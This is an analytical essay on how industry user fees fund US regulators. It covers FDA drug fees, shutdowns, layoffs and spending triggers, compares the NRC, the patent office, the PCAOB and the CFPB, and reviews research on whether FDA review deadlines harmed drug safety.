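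The 2018–19 government shutdown lasted 35 days. According to The Gray Sheet, a backlog of device applications was growing as the shutdown entered its second month, and the trade body AdvaMed proposed a law to let companies submit applications and pay the fees for them during shutdowns.

The FDA was better prepared for the 2025 shutdown, which lasted 43 days from 1 October. It had $335 million of drug fees available, enough for about eleven and a half weeks. The FDA lists a lapse in appropriations among the risks this reserve is meant to cover. Although the reserve was large enough to outlast the shutdown, the FDA was still barred from collecting new fees. The law also restricts drug fees to drug review, so the FDA could not use them to pay for other work, such as food inspections.

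### The layoffs of April 2025

On 1 April 2025 the FDA began laying off about 3,500 people. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA’s User Fee Programs at a Crossroads* (2025), the cuts spared the medical officers who review products, but many of the people who worked with them lost their jobs, including project managers and staff who check drug labels. The FDA also kept its inspectors but closed the office that booked their travel.

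The FDA had also lost about half of its user fee negotiating team to layoffs and departures by early April, according to Gaffney (2025), in *Following layoffs, the future of FDA’s user fee programs*. BioSpace's *FDA’s User Fee Negotiation Teams Gutted by Layoffs* reports that those dismissed included the head and deputy head negotiators for one of the fee agreements, who had no chance to hand over their work.

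The remaining staff worried about the triggers. Public money spent on reviews includes salaries, so the loss of enough publicly funded staff could push that spending below the legal minimum. Gaffney worked out from the agency's accounts how close each programme had come in fiscal year 2024:

| Fee programme | Minimum public spending | Actual public spending | Margin above minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
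| Prescription drugs | $278.5 million | $395.0 million | 42% |
| Medical devices | $240.9 million | $280.0 million | 16% |
| Generic drugs | $127.7 million | $149.6 million | 17% |
| Biosimilars | $25.9 million | $35.8 million | 38% |
| Non-prescription drugs | $12.9 million | $38.2 million | 196% |

The biosimilar programme had come close to missing its trigger more than once, and employees who missed it could in principle face a fine or jail, according to Citeline's *How Math Errors May Have Cost US FDA Millions In PDUFA Fees*. The FDA met the 2025 legal conditions for brand-name drugs, biosimilars (FDA's *FY 2025 BsUFA Financial Report*) and generics (FDA's *FY 2025 GDUFA Financial Report*).

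Drug review held up fairly well that year. On preliminary figures, the FDA met or exceeded eight of its ten review goals. Staff time spent on drug review rose from 5,001 to 5,153 full-time years. But this total makes staffing look better than it was, because half of the fiscal year had passed before the layoffs and the count includes approved leave. The centre that reviews most drugs lost 41 staff-years, while headquarters gained 123.

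The FDA also had trouble using its money to hire staff. In 2025 it spent 8 percent less fee money than its revenue target, and the available reserve grew by $117 million. The drug centre filled only one of the four reviewer posts that the FDA had created to handle extra work. Hiring limits help to explain this, because a federal rule allowed the agency one new employee for every four who left, and fee funding did not exempt it.

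The shortage persisted in November 2026, when the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also had no permanent commissioner, and the White House had withdrawn its nominee, Heidi Overton, before the Senate committee voted (Shutt, 2026, *FDA will have to wait for a permanent commissioner*). The triggers set minimums for what Congress appropriates and what the FDA spends on reviews, but they do not restrict whom an administration dismisses or how long it leaves a post empty.

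### The squeeze on the FDA's other work

A rule that protects public spending on drug review can shift cuts to the agency's other work. GAO reported in *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) that the staff-years the FDA devoted to drug review rose from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,346 in 2000. Over the same period, staff-years for all its other work, including food safety and medical devices, fell from 7,736 to 6,571, and that work's share of the agency's spending fell from 83 to 71 percent.

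FDA officials told GAO that the agency had reduced spending on reviews of generic and non-prescription drugs and on factory inspections to help cover two other expenses. The first was extra spending on drug review. The FDA had to spend a minimum amount of public money on drug review each year, or it would lose its fees and have to lay off reviewers. Officials could not tell exactly how much they had spent until the year's accounts closed, so managers deliberately exceeded the minimum, by 3 to 10 percent in seven of the first nine years and by 23 and 18 percent in the other two. The second expense was about $250 million for pay rises that Congress had ordered but not funded.

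The fall in other programmes' share of the FDA's money, from 83 to 71 percent, overstates the harm done by the triggers. Most of the fall came from new fee money, which enlarged drug review without taking money from other programmes. Excluding drug fees, their share was about 83 percent in 1992 and 82 percent in 2000. The overshooting totalled about $107 million over nine years, less than half the cost of the unfunded pay rises. The loss of 1,165 staff-years is better evidence of a squeeze. When pay rises had to come from a fixed budget, managers could not safely take the money from drug review, so other programmes bore more of the cost.

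In 1997 the law required the FDA to spend at least $126 million of public money on drug review, and the agency spent $148 million. Congress then made the actual 1997 figure the base for every later minimum. If the FDA had spent only the required amount, the 2025 minimum would have been about $43 million lower.

In 2002 Congress loosened the rule to let the FDA spend up to 5 percent less than the minimum, provided that it lowers later fees by any part of the shortfall above 3 percent. Even so, agency sources warned in 2025 that the House spending bill for fiscal year 2026 would satisfy the trigger on total appropriations but might force the FDA to cut other programmes to keep enough public money in reviews, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*.

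### Would Congress have paid anyway?

Drug review has powerful supporters with or without user fees. Patients want new medicines, and companies would lobby for quick decisions even if taxpayers covered the whole cost. Congress might therefore have funded the work anyway, and the fees may have changed only who paid.

The best support for this view is the FDA's total appropriation, which in 2025 was more than twice the level the trigger required, so the trigger can't explain most of it. Congress also restored the whole agency's public funding after the sequester and rejected the proposed 2018 cut to it.

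Companies and the FDA, however, turned to user fees after it became apparent that Congress would not appropriate enough to improve reviews significantly, according to O'Leary's *Funding the FDA* (2013). Not everyone accepts that money was the main problem. Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* finds little evidence that changes in the FDA's budget had affected review speed before 1992. A study by researchers at Michigan and Harvard, described in Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), found that the fee programme had not shortened approval times. GAO concluded the opposite, that the fees paid for more reviewers and so got drugs to patients sooner. But Congress could have declined to provide the money whether or not it sped up reviews.

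Public money for drug review was 22 percent above the inflation-adjusted minimum in 2005, based on figures in the FDA's (2006) financial report, and 39 percent above it in 2025. Fee spending, adjusted for inflation in the same way, grew more than eightfold between 1997 and 2025. To replace the fees in 2025, Congress would have had to raise the FDA's total appropriation by nearly 40 percent.

Congress may have held back funding because companies were paying, so these figures can't show what it would have done without fees. Most likely, it would have kept drug review going, but with far fewer people. The staff losses elsewhere in the FDA during the 1990s are consistent with this, although the triggers caused some of them.

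### The politics of the 2027 renewal

At the start of 2025, some people in the administration seemed to oppose the fees. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had suggested that the fees led the FDA to favour companies over public health. Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, also worried about industry influence. Calley Means, an adviser to Kennedy, wanted drug companies to stop funding the agency altogether, according to Gibson Dunn. Kennedy could have kept FDA staff out of the fee negotiations or rejected any agreement they reached.

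He evidently did neither. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the administration appeared to have set its unease aside and taken a pragmatic approach. The administration also saw the renewal as a way to encourage companies to run early trials in the United States. Ending the fees would have meant finding well over $1 billion a year for drug review or accepting much slower decisions, and the administration was trying to cut spending. That was probably a strong reason to keep the fees, though it is hard to know how much it mattered.

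Industry has lobbied for renewal throughout. BIO (2026) urged Congress to pass the new agreement by 30 September 2027. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a vote well before then and supported using some of the fees to restore reviewer numbers after the workforce cuts, which earlier fees had not prevented.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. A senior FDA official does not expect the result to affect renewal of the user fees, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, expects the new majority to defend normal procedure at the FDA more firmly, but also to worry drug companies with hearings and bills on prices. Hobbs thinks the industry may still have to help get the fee bill passed.

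Bernie Sanders, who in 2025 was the most senior member of the Democratic caucus on the Senate health committee, could delay the bill or demand changes before advancing it if he becomes chairman. He has voted against fee bills before and has complained that they let industry regulate itself. The administration has to send its package to Congress by 15 January 2027, which leaves lawmakers eight and a half months to pass it.

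## When companies defend the regulator they pay for and when they try to shrink it

Drug companies lobbied for the FDA's funding because they needed its decisions quickly. If industry funding generally makes an agency durable, companies that pay for other agencies should defend them too, but only some do. Patent applicants once offered to pay higher fees in return for a better-funded patent office. Owners of nuclear reactors have complained for years that their regulator costs too much for the work it does.

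The table lists three agencies funded mainly by fees. It also includes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress freed from the yearly budget vote without making any industry pay for it.

| Agency | Who pays | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Reactor owners, other licence holders and applicants | Licensing, inspection, research and rule-making |
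| Patent and Trademark Office | Applicants and owners of patents and trademarks | Examination of applications |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Listed companies and brokers | Oversight of the firms that audit them |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank | Oversight of consumer lending |

### Reactor owners and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

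In 1985 Congress told the NRC to recover a third of its budget from the companies it regulates. A 1990 law raised the share to about 100 percent, excluding a few activities. Congress lowered the share to 90 percent by 2005, then restored it to about 100 percent, again with exclusions, in the 2018 Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA).

How the NRC sets its fees explains much of how the companies that pay them behave. Congress decides the agency's budget, and the NRC then collects most of it in fees. For fiscal year 2026 the budget was $971.5 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Taxpayers covered $152.6 million for work excluded from fee recovery, and fees had to raise $818.8 million. The NRC expected to bill $188.2 million of that for specific jobs, mostly by the hour, and to raise the other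 $630.6 million through annual fees.

Drug fees add to public funding, so a drug company that pays more gets more reviewers. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fees only reimburse a budget that Congress has already set. If Congress cuts that budget by a million dollars, the fee payers save roughly a million dollars.

The NRC charged each of the 95 operating reactors $5,554,000 in annual fees for 2026, up from $5,319,000 the year before. It started with the $682.4 million it had budgeted for this group, subtracted the $158.6 million it expected to bill for specific work, made small adjustments and divided the rest by 95. Under that formula, cutting the group's budget by $10 million would save each reactor's owner about $105,000 a year. The owner must pay the fee as long as the plant runs, and paying it does not speed up any particular decision.

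Under this formula, greater efficiency can show up as higher annual fees. The NRC now needs far fewer staff hours to renew a reactor's licence, which is one reason its expected billing for specific work on reactors fell by $15.5 million in 2026. But the budget for reactors rose by $13.5 million, so annual fees had to fill the gap. They would have risen further if the Palisades plant in Michigan had not returned to service and started paying a share.

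The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, had already complained about this pattern. Uhle (2024), in *Industry Comments on Fiscal Year 2024 Proposed Fee Rule*, calculated that the NRC's billings for specific work had fallen 24 percent in five years. Because the hourly rate rose over the same period, the amount of work had fallen further, by about 34 percent, yet the budget for operating reactors had grown. Annual fees covered 68 percent of that budget in 2019 and 76 percent in 2024.

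Uhle wanted the NRC to use unspent fees from earlier years, known as carryover, to reduce the next bills. She also objected to about $6 million in the 2024 budget that subsidised rent in an NRC building for two other agencies, including the FDA.

Small groups of payers had another grievance. Eight facilities that make or process nuclear fuel faced fee increases of about 19 percent in 2023 and about 22 percent in 2024. The number of research reactors paying annual fees was about to fall from three to two, and Uhle expected the NRC to cut its spending on them to match. When one payer leaves a group, the others must cover its share unless the agency spends less, so they have a reason to ask for cuts.

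NEIMA contains two limits that address such complaints. The U.S. Code (2018) requires the NRC to try to keep a reactor's annual fee at or below its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. The NRC must also limit spending on corporate support, meaning overheads such as offices, computers and personnel staff, to a share of its budget request that started at 30 percent and was due to fall to 28 percent in 2025. Both limits apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC's 2025 request put corporate support at 31.9 percent, according to Uhle.

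This doesn't show that reactor owners want weaker safety rules. Uhle asked in the letter for lower bills and a budget that followed the workload, and a regulator with less to do may well need less money. Owners also have a reason to want a credible NRC, because a serious accident at one plant would hurt them all. But each owner benefits from the NRC's credibility however much it pays, while the annual fee appears directly in its own accounts.

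### Developers of new reactors

A company with a new reactor design is more like a drug company, because it cannot build without the NRC's approval and loses time and money while it waits. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a group that promotes advanced reactors, argued that the fee system limited the NRC's ability to review new designs and slowed innovation. The NRC also bills by the hour, so a more thorough review costs the applicant more. At the 2026 rate of $337 an hour, an extra thousand hours of staff time would cost $337,000.

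Congress responded in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which created a lower hourly rate for applicants with advanced designs. In 2026 it was $154, less than half the standard rate, because it covers the pay of the reactor safety staff who do the work but not overheads. Taxpayers paid $19.4 million of those overheads that year. Developers therefore want a capable NRC but would like somebody else to pay for more of it, which is understandable because many of them have no reactor running and nothing to sell yet.

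### The 2025 order to reform the NRC

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which directed the NRC to reorganise and cut staff. It allowed some offices to grow, including those that license new reactors. The order also called for fixed deadlines on decisions and caps on the fees for them.

The NRC was already losing staff. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, said that 143 had left between January and June 2025, along with several senior managers, according to Gardner. The 2026 budget assumed about 121 fewer full-time staff in direct safety and licensing work, mainly because of voluntary resignations, some under a government-wide programme that encouraged staff to leave. The total budget still rose by $27.4 million, mostly for work on advanced reactors and an office relocation. As at the FDA that year, fees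 continued to bring in money but did not prevent the loss of staff.

The departures raised the NRC's standard hourly rate by 5.9 percent, because overheads barely fell and the agency had to spread them over fewer working hours.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance gave the order qualified praise but warned against cuts to NRC staff and funding, according to Utility Dive. An expert group at the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, cautioned against slashing the workforce, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported. Both organisations favour nuclear power, but neither runs power reactors or pays the annual fee on them. When the NRC consulted on its 2026 fees, after the staff losses, some commenters still objected to the overall size of its budget. Several again asked the NRC to use carryover to reduce annual fees. The NRC answered that it could not do this unless Congress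 directed it to and cut the year's budget to match.

The NRC's fee caps took effect on 1 October 2026. If a review costs more than its cap, and the applicant is not to blame, neither the applicant nor other licence holders will pay the excess. Some commenters feared that staff would avoid work that might go over a cap. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) opposed the caps even though developers stood to save money from them. It argued that no law authorised the caps, and that Congress had funded the discounts in the ADVANCE Act but not the caps. The NRC replied that the exclusions in its fee law gave it a way to deal with any excess. Taxpayers would presumably pay it.

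The NRC has since begun changing its safety regulations. In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. A month later it finalised the first major change under the order, a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects (Hale 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). Industry funding did not protect the NRC from a president who wanted to change it.

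### Patent applicants and the fees Congress kept

Patent applicants are close to ideal payers by the logic of the FDA case. Only the Patent and Trademark Office can grant a US patent, and a company can use one to raise money or enter a market. Since the early 1990s the office has had to fund itself from fees. But the U.S. Code's *Patent and Trademark Office funding* lets the office spend those fees only in the amounts that appropriations acts provide. Whenever applicants paid more than Congress had allowed the office to spend, lawmakers could use the difference elsewhere in the budget.

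More than $750 million in fees paid to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) went to other government operations between 1992 and 2004, according to *Diversion of USPTO User Fees* by the Institute for Policy Innovation, an advocacy group. The institute blamed this for the office's failure to hire and keep enough examiners as applications increased.

In 2004 the companies that paid the fees generally agreed to pay more if Congress would permanently end the diversion. Congress raised the fees in its next spending act but did not end the diversion. The drug industry had protected itself better in 1992, when Congress wrote the industry's conditions into the same law as the fees.

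Patent applicants did not get a remedy until 2011, when the America Invents Act set up a reserve fund for fees collected above the patent office's appropriation. Appropriators still decide when to release the money, but only the office can use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Appropriations Process*. The largest diversion on record, $209 million, also happened in 2011. It was about half of the $409.8 million in diverted fees that a patent owners' association counted for 2010 to 2014, according to IPWatchdog's *Diversion of USPTO user fees is a tax on innovation* (2016).

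Patent owners and their allies compiled most of these figures and had an interest in large ones, but the office's own request is consistent with them. *USPTO Eyes $1.17B In Unreleased Funds For Fee Relief* (Kass, 2021) reported that in 2021 the office was still trying to obtain $1.17 billion that it had collected before the 2011 Act and never received.

Applicants said they wanted a bigger office and were willing to pay for it, but Congress kept taking the money for most of two decades. Payers' support therefore does little for an agency whose fees still pass through the yearly budget, at least until the payers can win a change in the law. Even with the reserve fund, Congress can still withhold the money, though it is no longer tempted to spend it on something else.

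### Listed companies and the audit regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and brokers. It gets most of its money from an *accounting support fee*, an assessment paid by the audit firms' clients rather than the firms themselves. For 2026, listed companies owe $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*.

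A listed company does not apply to the board for anything, and if its audit is unremarkable, it might never notice that the board exists. The durability argument therefore gives little reason to expect such a company to defend the board's budget.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets that chamber's rules, found that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and senators dropped it. Because the board survived on procedural grounds, its survival is not evidence that the companies paying for it defended it.

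The SEC must approve the board's budget each year. In January 2026 it approved a budget that cut spending by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million and reduced the support fee from $375.9 million to $306 million. The board expected to end the year with 817 staff, down from 864, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. The chair's pay dropped by 52 percent and the other members' pay by 42 percent.

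In *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the fee is the PCAOB's main source of money and "functions as a tax" on those who pay it (Atkins, 2026). He also said that the board's mission "remains crucial", according to CFO Dive. The comparison with a tax is fair, because companies pay only because the law requires it, and they would not easily see any loss from a lower fee.

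The cut shows how the SEC treated the fee but not what the companies thought of it, so this case is weaker evidence about payers than the nuclear one, where the trade body complained in writing.

### The CFPB, which charges nobody

The 2010 law that created the CFPB lets it draw money each quarter from the Federal Reserve, up to a yearly cap that rises with labour costs. This gives it a lasting legal source of funding, but unlike the OCC, it does not charge the firms it oversees, so it has no fee-paying firms to defend it politically.

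A trade association for payday lenders, which make small short-term loans at high cost and are regulated by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, argued in court that the bureau's funding was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court upheld the funding in 2024, but the ruling left Congress free to change the arrangement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget*.

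In July 2025, Congress passed a budget law that cut the bureau's funding cap for fiscal year 2025 from $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The bureau had requested $729 million the year before. Because its funding did not need a yearly vote, the bureau had been protected from small cuts in ordinary years, but Congress could still cut the cap sharply with a single vote.

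The administration then tried to stop the money entirely. By law, the transfers come out of the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". In November 2025 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the Federal Reserve had no such earnings while it was running at a loss. The bureau told a court it expected to run out of money early in 2026.

That December, Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the theory in a case brought by a staff union, calling it a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 a second judge ordered the bureau to keep requesting funds indefinitely (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). A third judge reached a similar conclusion in September (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026), after the administration had suspended the policy.

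The Trump administration also planned to cut the bureau's workforce immediately by about two-thirds, but an appeals court blocked the plan in June 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). The next month Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, told a House panel that it should not "exist in its current form" and asked lawmakers to limit its funding and authority further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

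The CFPB still has money and staff largely because judges enforced the law that funds it. They could not restore the $377 million that Congress cut from its funding cap, because Congress made that cut by law.

Fees would probably not have saved the bureau. Lenders gain little from a faster or larger CFPB, since it mostly checks and punishes them rather than granting permissions. If Congress had charged them for that work, they would probably have asked for a smaller bill, as reactor owners did, and had an extra reason to resent the agency.

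### What makes payers defend an agency

Payers defend an agency when each of them needs a decision that only the agency can make, and when waiting for it costs more than the fee. Drug companies and patent applicants are in this position. Reactor owners mostly are not, and listed companies get no decision from the audit board. Reactor developers and owners make the most useful comparison, because both deal with the NRC under the same laws. Developers need approvals, and their advocates asked for more capacity at the agency, while the owners' trade body asked for a smaller budget.

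Whether a fee is annual doesn't seem to affect companies' support for a regulator much. Annual fees supply about 77 percent of the NRC's fee income and 80 percent of the FDA's drug fee income. But drug companies keep submitting new products, while a reactor owner that already has its licence may need only occasional permissions for many years. An agency could therefore lose its payers' support as an industry matures and applications dwindle, even if the fee law stayed the same.

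For companies to defend a regulator, their fees also have to improve the service they want. Drug companies demanded this in 1992, and patent applicants made it their condition for higher fees in 2004. At the NRC, where fees cover a fixed budget, payers have more to gain from cutting that budget than from defending it. They also objected to subsidising the FDA's rent. The sum was small, but charges like this make a fee feel like a tax.

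Well-organised fee payers help an agency only if they already want it to have more money. The nuclear industry is compact and has an expert trade body, which it has used to argue for lower fees.

Fee payers' support helps an agency only if it influences whoever controls the money. Until 2011, patent applicants' support did not secure the patent office's funding, because Congress could collect their fees and spend them elsewhere. The CFPB had good legal access to money, but no industry wanted it funded. An agency needs both legal access to its funding and support from those who pay. Even then, a president can strip it of staff while the fees keep coming in, as happened to some extent at both the FDA and the NRC in 2025.

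## Whether negotiated review deadlines made drugs less safe

Drug companies support the FDA's fees because the fees bring quicker decisions. Critics argue that the speed has made patients less safe. They say that the companies paying for drug review negotiate its deadlines, that reviewers then decide close to those deadlines, and that in the rush they miss dangers they would have caught with more time.

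Companies do pay user fees and negotiate review deadlines, and those deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. It is much less certain that hurried decisions led to more dangerous drugs. Researchers have argued about this since 2008, and several of those who see no link worked for the FDA.

### Why reviews got faster

Review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. Berndt and colleagues published these figures in 2005 and credited the Act with about two thirds of the fall, according to Grabowski and Wang in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* The rest continued a decline that had begun before the Act.

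User fees could have affected drug safety in two opposite ways, and we can't tell from theory which effect is larger. Grabowski and Wang describe a curve on which shorter reviews carry more risk. A deadline moves the FDA along this curve towards faster, riskier reviews. But fees also pay for more reviewers, which lowers the whole curve, so a review of any given length misses fewer problems.

In a 2003 Michigan and Harvard study, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more staff from the effect of who paid for them. They found that the fee programme itself had not shortened approval times, and credited the larger staff instead, whoever paid for it. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) similarly found that, even after allowing for deadlines, each extra employee at the FDA's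 drug centre was associated with a rise of about 0.1 percent in the rate at which the FDA approved drugs.

If that is right, Congress could have achieved much of the speedup with tax money. But staff size can't explain why approvals cluster in particular months.

### Decisions cluster at the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the rate at which the FDA approved drugs still waiting for a decision. For priority drugs, which have a six-month deadline, this rate rose eightfold between the fourth month and the sixth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the Act, the FDA was less likely to approve such a drug in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

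Standard drugs provide a better test because their deadline changed, from 12 months under the original Act to 10 months after the 1997 renewal. The table gives approval rates relative to the baseline in the researchers' model.

| Month of review | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The peak moved when the deadline moved, and it is hard to think of an explanation other than the deadline itself. But the monthly estimates are rough, and the drop just after the 10-month deadline is not statistically significant.

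The FDA had good reason to finish reviews by their deadlines, because a late review did not count towards the 90 percent goal. Carpenter and colleagues add that missing the goals put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, along with the jobs of the staff those fees paid for.

Regulators also rush when no formal deadline is near. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that December accounted for 18.6 percent of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, more than twice the average for other months. They knew of no country that graded its regulator on output at the end of the calendar year, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. They think officials simply like to finish pending work before the year ends.

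Drugs approved in these busy periods later had more reports of side effects, including deaths, although those approved in December were no more novel than the others. This supports the critics' belief that haste is dangerous, but it also suggests that some haste would remain even if companies had no say over the deadlines.

### The 2008 study and the FDA's challenge

In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or later received a black box warning, the most serious warning on a drug label. By their count, 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

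The FDA could not reproduce the numbers and prepared a detailed letter to the journal, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also objected that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

That objection is hard to reconcile with the study's data, in which only 88 of 314 drugs, or 28 percent, were in the near-deadline group. The two sides may have counted differently. In the 2012 paper, Carpenter's group measures review time from the date a company first submits its application. If the FDA rejected a drug and then approved it at the deadline of a second review, Throckmorton would count it as near-deadline but Carpenter would not.

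Carpenter replied with a 151-page memo and released his raw data. He admitted that his team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings" but said the FDA had missed some too. In the corrected data, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines had a severe problem, compared with 5 percent of the other 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

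The link remained, but the near-deadline rate was now about three times the other rate, down from nearly five times. These percentages also come from very few drugs, about 13 in one group and 11 in the other, so four or five missed warnings make a large difference.

### Later tests of the same claim

Carpenter and colleagues (2012) tested the safety claim on 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They allowed for the disease each drug treated, the number of existing drugs for that disease, priority status, the company's experience and the year. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. They also had more safety alerts.

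The withdrawal figure is very imprecise because so few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. The reported standard error implies a true value anywhere between about 1.5 and 30.

FDA economists disputed this paper as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the paper had clear data errors and omitted obvious confounding variables. When they corrected the data and added variables they thought plausible, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

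Some of the same economists later contributed to a separate study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). It covered more than 200 small-molecule drugs that companies submitted from November 1997 and launched before 2010. Eleven later left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new black box warnings. RAPS reported that how close to the review deadline the FDA had approved a drug did not predict either outcome.

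A different team, Downing and colleagues, found the opposite that year in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017). Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The team followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They recorded 123 events: three withdrawals, 61 black box warnings and 59 safety communications, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*.

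Downing's team counted more kinds of event than the FDA's economists did, which may be why it found a link and they did not. Nearly half of its events were safety communications, which the economists left out, and it also included biologics. More events make a modest difference easier to detect, but a safety communication is often much less serious than a withdrawal.

The association is therefore probably real, though smaller than Carpenter first reported, but deadlines may not have caused it. Suppose the FDA approves easy applications early and turns down seriously flawed ones, which come back months later with better evidence. The drugs it approves right at the deadline would then tend to be the doubtful ones in between, and they would have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. Researchers can adjust for the disease a drug treats and its priority status, but they have no good measure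 of how doubtful its application looked to reviewers.

Carpenter and colleagues also had to leave out drugs the FDA never approved, because the agency does not consistently release data on them. Deadlines may have led reviewers to turn down some good drugs they would have approved with another month. Such mistakes would also hurt patients, but a study of approved drugs cannot detect them.

### What a hurried reviewer might miss

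A longer review would not reveal every danger, because some side effects are too rare to show up in the trials. Companies commonly test a drug on several thousand people before applying, and Grabowski and Wang note that trials of this size would not normally detect a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Schick and colleagues concluded that the problems behind later warnings and withdrawals could not be seen in the data available during review.

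But besides looking for hidden side effects, reviewers settle the dose, the conditions the drug may treat and the warnings on its label, and they often do the label last. When the health department's inspector general surveyed FDA staff in 2003, some said they had too little time to review and debate applications, especially near the end of a review, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Both staff and inspectors worried that deadlines left less room to consult outside advisers and encouraged a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process".

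Carpenter and colleagues found some support for this in records of the FDA's advisory committees, the panels of outside experts who discuss difficult applications in public. Drugs with review deadlines were less likely to go before a committee than drugs without them. Drugs approved just before the deadline seemed even less likely to, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

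A deadline would most plausibly do harm by rushing the label, because reviewers who have found a drug's dangers can still describe them badly. The survey is useful because it comes from people who did the work, but staff in most offices would like more time, and the reviewers' worries don't show how many labels came out worse.

### Whether shorter reviews led to more side effects

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied whether the length of a review, rather than its deadline, was related to the safety of 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. Doctors and patients reported 96,751 serious reactions in the first two years after approval, including 17,797 deaths. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions and 11 percent more deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government's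 health research agency.

Average review times in Olson's sample fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–92 to under 17 months for those approved from 1996 onward. At the same rate, that fall would correspond to about 17 percent more reported serious reactions.

Grabowski and Wang, also writing in 2008, found no such link in 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002. In one version of their model, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug each year, but they suspected that a few unusual drugs had produced this result. Novelty mattered much more, as a priority drug had about 57 more reports of serious adverse events a year than an otherwise similar standard drug. The average for all drugs was 60.

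Where a drug went on sale first also mattered. A drug that reached the United States a year after its first launch abroad had about 20 fewer serious reports a year than one launched in the United States first, presumably because the FDA and doctors could learn from foreign patients. Faster American reviews are one reason new drugs now often reach Americans first, so some of the Act's effect on safety may come from this loss of foreign experience. Olson's study and Grabowski and Wang's both adjusted for launch delays, so their estimates for review time exclude that part of the effect.

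Neither study is clearly better. Both cover similar years and rely on voluntary reports, which miss many reactions and can't prove that a drug caused the ones they include.

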